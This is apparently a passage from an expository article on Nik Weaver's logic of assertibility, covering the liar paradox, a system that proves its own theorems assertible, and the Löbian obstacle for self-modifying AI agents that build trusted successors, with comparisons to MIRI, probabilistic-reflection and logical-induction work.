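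The same problem arises for every sentence A. A contradiction implies everything, so □⊥ implies □A, and ¬¬□⊥ therefore gives ¬¬□A. If the axioms are consistent, they can never show that a sentence is *not* assertible, however absurd it is. Leigh and Rathjen (2012), in *The Friedman-Sheard programme in intuitionistic logic*, found the same thing for truth and called it peculiar. They took fifteen common principles about truth and worked out which combinations are consistent with intuitionistic arithmetic. One consistent combination includes counterparts of all six of Weaver's laws, along with release as a rule, even though capture and that rule are inconsistent in classical logic. It also includes two laws that Weaver omits: □(for some n, A(n)) implies "for some n, □A(n)", and □A → □B implies □(A → B). These two laws could therefore be added without contradiction, though this doesn't show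 that they are true of assertibility.

### Growing sets of rejected sentences

Weaver's laws do not prove 0 = 1. If we interpret □ so that every sentence counts as assertible, all six laws are true and 0 = 1 is still false. This doesn't settle whether the laws prove □⊥, which would be nearly as bad. Weaver's own proof rules out both, assuming the arithmetical axioms are true. It builds a set of rejected sentences in stages 0, 1, 2 and so on, and no sentence ever leaves the set.

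- False equations such as 0 = 1 go in at stage 0.
- □A goes in one stage after A, so no sentence of the form □A goes in at stage 0.
- "A and B" goes in if either part is in the set, and "A or B" if both are.
- "For all n, A(n)" goes in if at least one instance is in the set, and "for some n, A(n)" if all of them are.
- A → B goes in if, at this stage or an earlier one, B is in the set and A is not.

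The sentence L is □L → ⊥. At stage 0 the set contains ⊥ but not □L, so L goes in. The sentence ¬□⊥, which is □⊥ → ⊥, goes in for the same reason. At stage 1, □L and □⊥ go in because L and ⊥ went in at stage 0.

The sentence ¬L is L → ⊥, so it could enter the set only at a stage when the set contained ⊥ but not L. There is no such stage, so ¬L never enters. ¬¬□⊥ stays out for the same reason, since ¬□⊥ is in the set from the start. The two principles that caused trouble both enter the set, □L → L at stage 0 and "□L or ¬□L" at stage 1.

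The set of rejected sentences contains both □⊥ and ¬□⊥, so rejecting a sentence does not mean accepting its negation. Weaver checks that no axiom ever enters the set. Inferring B from A and A → B cannot lead into the set either, because if B enters while A is still outside, A → B enters too. So no theorem is in the set. Since ⊥ enters at stage 0, □⊥ at stage 1, □□⊥ at stage 2 and so on, none of these is a theorem.

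*Reasoning about Constructive Concepts* (Weaver 2011) proves that a system of concepts is consistent by extending the stages into the transfinite. In this system, falling under a concept means provably satisfying it. If R is the concept of provably not falling under oneself, the system proves that "R does not fall under R" is false and that "R falls under R" is weakly false, so Russell's paradox does not arise.

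### Truth for every meaningful sentence

In 2011 Weaver wrote, "What we cannot have is a global classical truth predicate." His two 2025 papers introduce a single truth predicate T that applies to sentences containing T, and they restrict the T-scheme to meaningful sentences. Writing M(A) for "A is meaningful", the main law is

M(A) → □(T(A) ↔ A)

In other words, if A is meaningful, the T-scheme for A is assertible. The law needs the □ because a compound sentence is meaningful only if all its parts are. If A were gibberish, "if A is meaningful, then A is true if and only if A" would be gibberish too. With the □, the law mentions A without asserting it. Under two further laws, everything assertible is meaningful, and if A is not meaningful, "A is not true" is assertible.

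Let Λ be the classical liar sentence, ¬T(Λ). If Λ is meaningful, the T-scheme for it is assertible, and it follows that a contradiction is assertible (□⊥). If Λ is not meaningful, then "Λ is not true" is assertible. But this sentence is Λ itself, so Λ is meaningful after all, a contradiction. Λ is therefore not meaningless. Weaver concludes that we can't sensibly ask whether the liar is true, because the definition of truth has one clause for meaningful sentences and another for meaningless ones, and we don't know which applies.

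Weaver proves that this reasoning is consistent for a small system called ATM, whose sentences are only about the assertibility, truth and meaningfulness of one another. The proof again uses rejected sentences, but in a more elaborate series of stages. It works whichever self-referential sentences the system includes, even "if this sentence is meaningful, it is not true", which is a natural attempt to bring the paradox back.

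This revises the 2011 position less than it may seem to. The T-scheme still can't be assertible for every sentence unless a contradiction is too. Weaver calls the new predicate classical because it satisfies the T-scheme where the scheme makes sense, but he reasons about it intuitionistically. ATM can prove a sentence meaningful only if the sentence is grounded, which roughly means that it does not refer to truth in a circular way. For individual sentences, then, T covers about the same ones as Kripke's predicate did. But Weaver can now generalize without first confining himself to one language or one level of a hierarchy. He can state that for any two meaningful sentences, it is assertible that their conjunction is true if and only if both of them are.

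## A system that proves its own theorems assertible

Weaver's general laws of assertibility don't refer to any particular formal system. In 2013 he added one more axiom to get a system that proves its own theorems assertible.

The construction starts with a theory S in the language of arithmetic. S can be PA, or PA with further axioms, as long as a computer could list them. We add the symbol □, the six laws, and the principles of logic and induction for sentences containing □. Call all of these the main axioms. Recognizing a main axiom is a mechanical task, so there is an arithmetical formula Ax(g) which states that g is the Gödel number of one. The new axiom, which Weaver calls the jump axiom, is

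for all g, Ax(g) → □(g)

In words, every main axiom is assertible. Call the complete system S⁺. From here on, Prov A means that S⁺ proves A.

Capture already gives □A for any single axiom A, but a proof can use capture only finitely many times, and there are infinitely many axioms because induction contributes one for each property. The jump axiom covers all the axioms in one sentence.

### From the axioms to every theorem

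S⁺ can now prove that all its theorems are assertible.

1. Every main axiom is assertible, by the jump axiom.
2. The jump axiom is not itself a main axiom, so it does not cover itself. But it is an axiom of S⁺, and capture applies to it like any other sentence. So the jump axiom is assertible too.
3. Weaver sets up the logic so that a proof has only one rule, which leads from A and A → B to B. If □A and □(A → B), then □B, by the law for →.
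4. By induction on the length of the proof, every line of it is assertible, including the last.

In full, the rule in step 3 leads from "for all n, A(n)" and "for all n, A(n) → B(n)" to "for all n, B(n)". The law for "all" handles this by splitting each assertible generalization into its instances and putting the results back together. The outcome is a single theorem of S⁺, assertible soundness:

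for all g, Prov(g) → □(g)

S⁺ can also prove that its own consistency is assertible. Let C(g) be the sentence "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S⁺". S⁺ can show that every C(g) is provable, by an argument Weaver takes from Feferman. Either g does not code such a proof, and a finite check confirms this, or it does, and then S⁺ is inconsistent and proves everything, including C(g). By assertible soundness, each C(g) is assertible. The law for "all" then makes "for all g, C(g)" assertible, and this is the statement that S⁺ is consistent:

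□Con(S⁺)

This theorem is less reassuring than it looks, because its proof does not rule out that S⁺ is inconsistent. If S⁺ is inconsistent, C(g) can be proved from the contradiction.

Löb's theorem limits which instances of Prov A → A the system S⁺ can prove. Assertible soundness is the schema Prov A → □A, and S⁺ has no way to get from □A to A. If we added release, S⁺ would prove Prov A → A for every A, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove every sentence. Similarly, Gödel's theorem prevents S⁺ from proving Con(S⁺), but not □Con(S⁺).

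Weaver leaves out even the release rule, although it would be consistent here if the axioms of S are true. Adding it would give a system stronger than S⁺, in which one use of the rule would turn □Con(S⁺) into Con(S⁺). But assertible soundness would become messier, since a theorem whose proof used the rule k times would get k + 1 boxes instead of one.

Not all six laws are necessary. Weaver (2015), in *A consistent formal system which verifies its own consistency*, obtained both results from the jump axiom, capture, the laws for "and" and →, and half of the law for "all".

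### What the theorem excludes

The interpretation on which every sentence is assertible makes the six laws and the jump axiom true. Weaver uses it to show that S⁺ is consistent whenever S is. But it also means that assertible soundness by itself doesn't rule out any theorem, since "Every theorem is assertible" is true on this interpretation because every sentence is assertible, including 0 = 1.

The same interpretation shows that □ adds nothing to what the system can prove about numbers. If S⁺ proves a sentence that does not contain □, we can replace every statement of the form "… is assertible" in the proof with 0 = 0. Each axiom then becomes something S already proves, so S can prove the sentence on its own.

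Nor can a classical logician avoid the interpretation by choosing a better one. Classically, ¬¬□⊥ amounts to □⊥, which makes every sentence assertible.

A separate theorem, which Weaver later called complete consistency, guarantees that □ is more selective than this. Suppose the axioms of S are true of the natural numbers, and let A be a false sentence of arithmetic. Then S⁺ does not prove A, □A, □□A, or A preceded by any other finite number of boxes. The proof uses the growing sets of rejected sentences. Stage 0 is the interpretation on which everything is assertible, and the later stages reject more.

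S⁺ cannot prove this theorem about itself, because doing so would prove its own consistency. The proof has to come from outside S⁺ and use assumptions beyond those of S. For ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, Weaver expects a version of the theorem to need inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist.

It is not enough for S to be consistent. Weaver's example is PA with the extra axiom ¬Con(PA), which states that PA is inconsistent. The axiom is false, but by Gödel's theorem it does not lead to a contradiction. With this theory as S, S⁺ proves that PA proves 0 = 1. Since S⁺ contains PA, it follows that S⁺ proves 0 = 1, and assertible soundness then gives

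□(0 = 1)

So this system has a false theorem that 0 = 1 is provable, and assertible soundness lets it go on to prove that 0 = 1 is assertible. Yet it proves assertible soundness and the assertibility of its own consistency, just as the system built on PA does. A machine that checked only for those two theorems could not determine which of the two systems it was using.

### Acting on what is assertible

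A machine that has proved □A still has not proved A, so Weaver changes the conditions under which it may act. Under his box rule, whenever a sentence A licenses an action, □A licenses it too.

This settles the case of M and its assistant M′, provided both reason within S⁺. When M′ reports a proof of A, M has Prov A as a premise. Assertible soundness then gives □A, so M may act without checking the proof line by line. The rule also helps when M works alone, since M might have a short proof that a proof of A exists even though the proof of A itself is far too long for M to write out.

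The simpler policy of letting M act on Prov A would also handle both cases, but it fails in others. Suppose M may act once it has proved "for all n, A(n)", but it has proved only that each A(n) is provable, as with the sentences C(g). Under this policy, M can't act. Better axioms can't fix this, because a consistent system that could always pass from "each instance is provable" to the general statement would prove its own consistency. But S⁺ can pass from "each instance is provable" to "each instance is assertible", and from there to □(for all n, A(n)), which the box rule accepts.

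M might also prove "A or A is provable" without proving either one. Weaver gave Muehlhauser an example with the spaceship and the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved. An engineer shows that if the hypothesis is true, the ship won't blow up, and that if it is false, there is a proof that the ship won't blow up. The ship is safe either way, but the engineer has neither a proof of safety nor a proof that such a proof exists. In S⁺, □A follows in both cases, from A by capture and from Prov A by assertible soundness.

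Weaver shows that a cruder policy, ignoring the words "is provable" wherever they occur, would be unsafe. PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1. Without the references to proof, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false. The box rule avoids this because assertible soundness leads only from Prov A to □A, so it does not let M rewrite the "if" part of the sentence.

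The box rule in effect makes the release law one of M's instructions instead of one of its beliefs. M concludes that the ship's safety is assertible, never that the ship is safe, and its designer has decided that this is good enough. If M reasoned with PA + ¬Con(PA), it would prove □A for every A, and the box rule would license every action that any sentence licenses. The simpler policy would be just as bad, since M would also prove Prov A for every A.

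In Weaver's defence, the designer need not leave the choice of S to the machine. A designer who accepts that the axioms of PA are true can prove complete consistency and so be sure that M, reasoning from PA, will never act on a false sentence of arithmetic. M can then use its own results about provability, which Löb's theorem had made useless to it. It can even act on the consistency of S⁺, which it cannot prove. I think this is a real gain, but it depends on the designer's trust in the axioms.

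The post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes a similar division of labour within an agent, which would hold the soundness of its logic as a belief about how the logic relates to the world, not as an axiom. A commenter objected that the logic together with this belief is just a larger system, which asserts the soundness of the smaller one but not its own. The objection applies here once M has to do the designer's job. To choose a reasoning system for another machine as strong as itself, M would need the complete consistency theorem for S⁺, which it cannot prove within S⁺.

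### Handing over to a successor

M′ only looked for proofs. If M activates a successor that acts on its own, M has to approve in advance whatever the successor may do. Weaver cautiously suggests not allowing M to activate such a successor. Designers could restrict the second machine to proving theorems, and could bar a self-modifying machine from rewriting certain parts of its code.

If the successor must act, Weaver's idea is to have it require one box fewer than its builder. Let B be the statement that the ship won't blow up. By capture, □B is weaker than B, □□B is weaker still, and so on. As he explained to Muehlhauser, an agent that accepts B with nine boxes can build a successor that requires eight. If the successor proves B with eight boxes, that statement is provable, so by assertible soundness it is assertible, which adds the ninth box. The successor can build another agent that requires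 seven, but the chain ends with an agent that has to prove B itself.

To make the chain endless, Weaver adds constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with an axiom for each stating that it is one more than the next. The first agent may act if it can prove the statement that its action leads to the goal, preceded by κ₁ boxes. The second needs κ₂ boxes, and so on. No ordinary numbers fit all these axioms, because counting down from an ordinary number eventually reaches zero. But a large enough κ₁ satisfies any finite selection of the axioms, and a proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of them. The axioms are therefore consistent with arithmetic, but they are true only in interpretations containing extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. Logicians call such numbers nonstandard, and Weaver uses the same word for his solution. He suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified very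 large number.

All the agents reason within the same system, and since no κ has a definite value, their requirements are effectively the same. However, Weaver assumes that assertible soundness and complete consistency carry over to the enlarged system. This is a large assumption for complete consistency, because he proved it for theories whose axioms are true of the ordinary numbers, and the axioms for the κ's are not true of those numbers.

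The first agent must also know that its successor will do something. But the successor could meet this condition by activating a third agent, which activates a fourth. Fallenstein and Soares (*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, 2014) call the general problem the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button pressed, no matter when. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a good argument that the button will be pressed anyway. So it waits. Every later self reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

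Weaver knew about the problem. He told Muehlhauser about a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that made precise his suspicion that only nonstandard solutions were possible. He also felt that "something essential is missing from our current problem description".

### Reception and other routes to self-trust

Weaver wrote the 2013 paper after a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and MIRI published Muehlhauser's interview with him. But Fallenstein and Soares, both at MIRI, do not cite him in their 2014 paper on the same problem. They describe an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true theorems, in which each theory can prove a limited form of soundness for the next. This form covers statements that a computer could check one time step at a time, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". Agents using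 these theories can approve an endless series of rewrites. For goals of this kind, this result is better than Weaver's because it needs no nonstandard numbers.

Reactions to *Truth and Assertibility* concentrated on its opening. Avron (2015), in *The liar "revenge"?*, called an argument about the liar on the first page "hopelessly circular" and said he hoped the rest of the book did not depend on it. Weaver (2017), in *The liar paradox*, replied to such criticism by quoting Math Reviews, which had called his "fresh and productive approach" a "major contribution". Neither comment addresses whether assertible soundness amounts to self-trust.

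Artemov argues that PA can prove its own consistency if we state it as a series of claims, one for each proof, that the proof does not end in 0 = 1. Given a proof, his procedure determines how complex its sentences are, uses a definition of truth for sentences of that complexity, and shows that every line is true. PA can verify that the procedure always works. Unlike the argument for C(g), his does not rely on an inconsistency to supply any of the proofs. But PA still cannot combine the separate claims into one, a step that Weaver's law for "all" allows under □.

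Other researchers have replaced proof with probability. MIRI's *New report* (2015) defended proof-based agents as the best available model, but conceded that real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes Paul Christiano's approach, in which a system assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities. If the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two values, the system is certain that it does, but it need not know the exact value. For example, the system gives the sentence "You assign this sentence a probability below 30%" a probability of almost exactly 30% and remains unsure which side of 30% that is. This avoids the liar paradox, but the proof that such probabilities exist gives no way to compute them. Fallenstein and Soares also report that the approach runs into the procrastination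 paradox in almost the same form.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, does provide an algorithm, though one far too slow to be practical. It revises its probabilities as it computes, and in the long run it defers to its later ones. If it supposes that it will later assign a sentence a high probability, it assigns that sentence a high probability now. This is closer to ordinary self-trust than □A is, but it concerns probabilities and gives no guarantee about any particular proof.

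Recent work by Schwarz suggests that the difficulty is not limited to formal provability. In *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, he considers someone whose mathematical beliefs could be listed by a computer and are consistent with PA. He shows that "my mathematical beliefs are consistent" cannot follow from those beliefs in PA, even if we don't assume they are true. He concludes that our concepts of mathematical knowledge and belief are subtly inconsistent. S⁺ is subject to the same limit, since it proves that its consistency is assertible but not that it is consistent.

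In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that a self-modifying program should have to supply a proof with each modification. The program can then check the proof instead of trusting whatever produced it. This is the line-by-line checking that M was trying to avoid, but checking a proof is usually much faster than finding one. Checking doesn't help when the proof is too long to write down.
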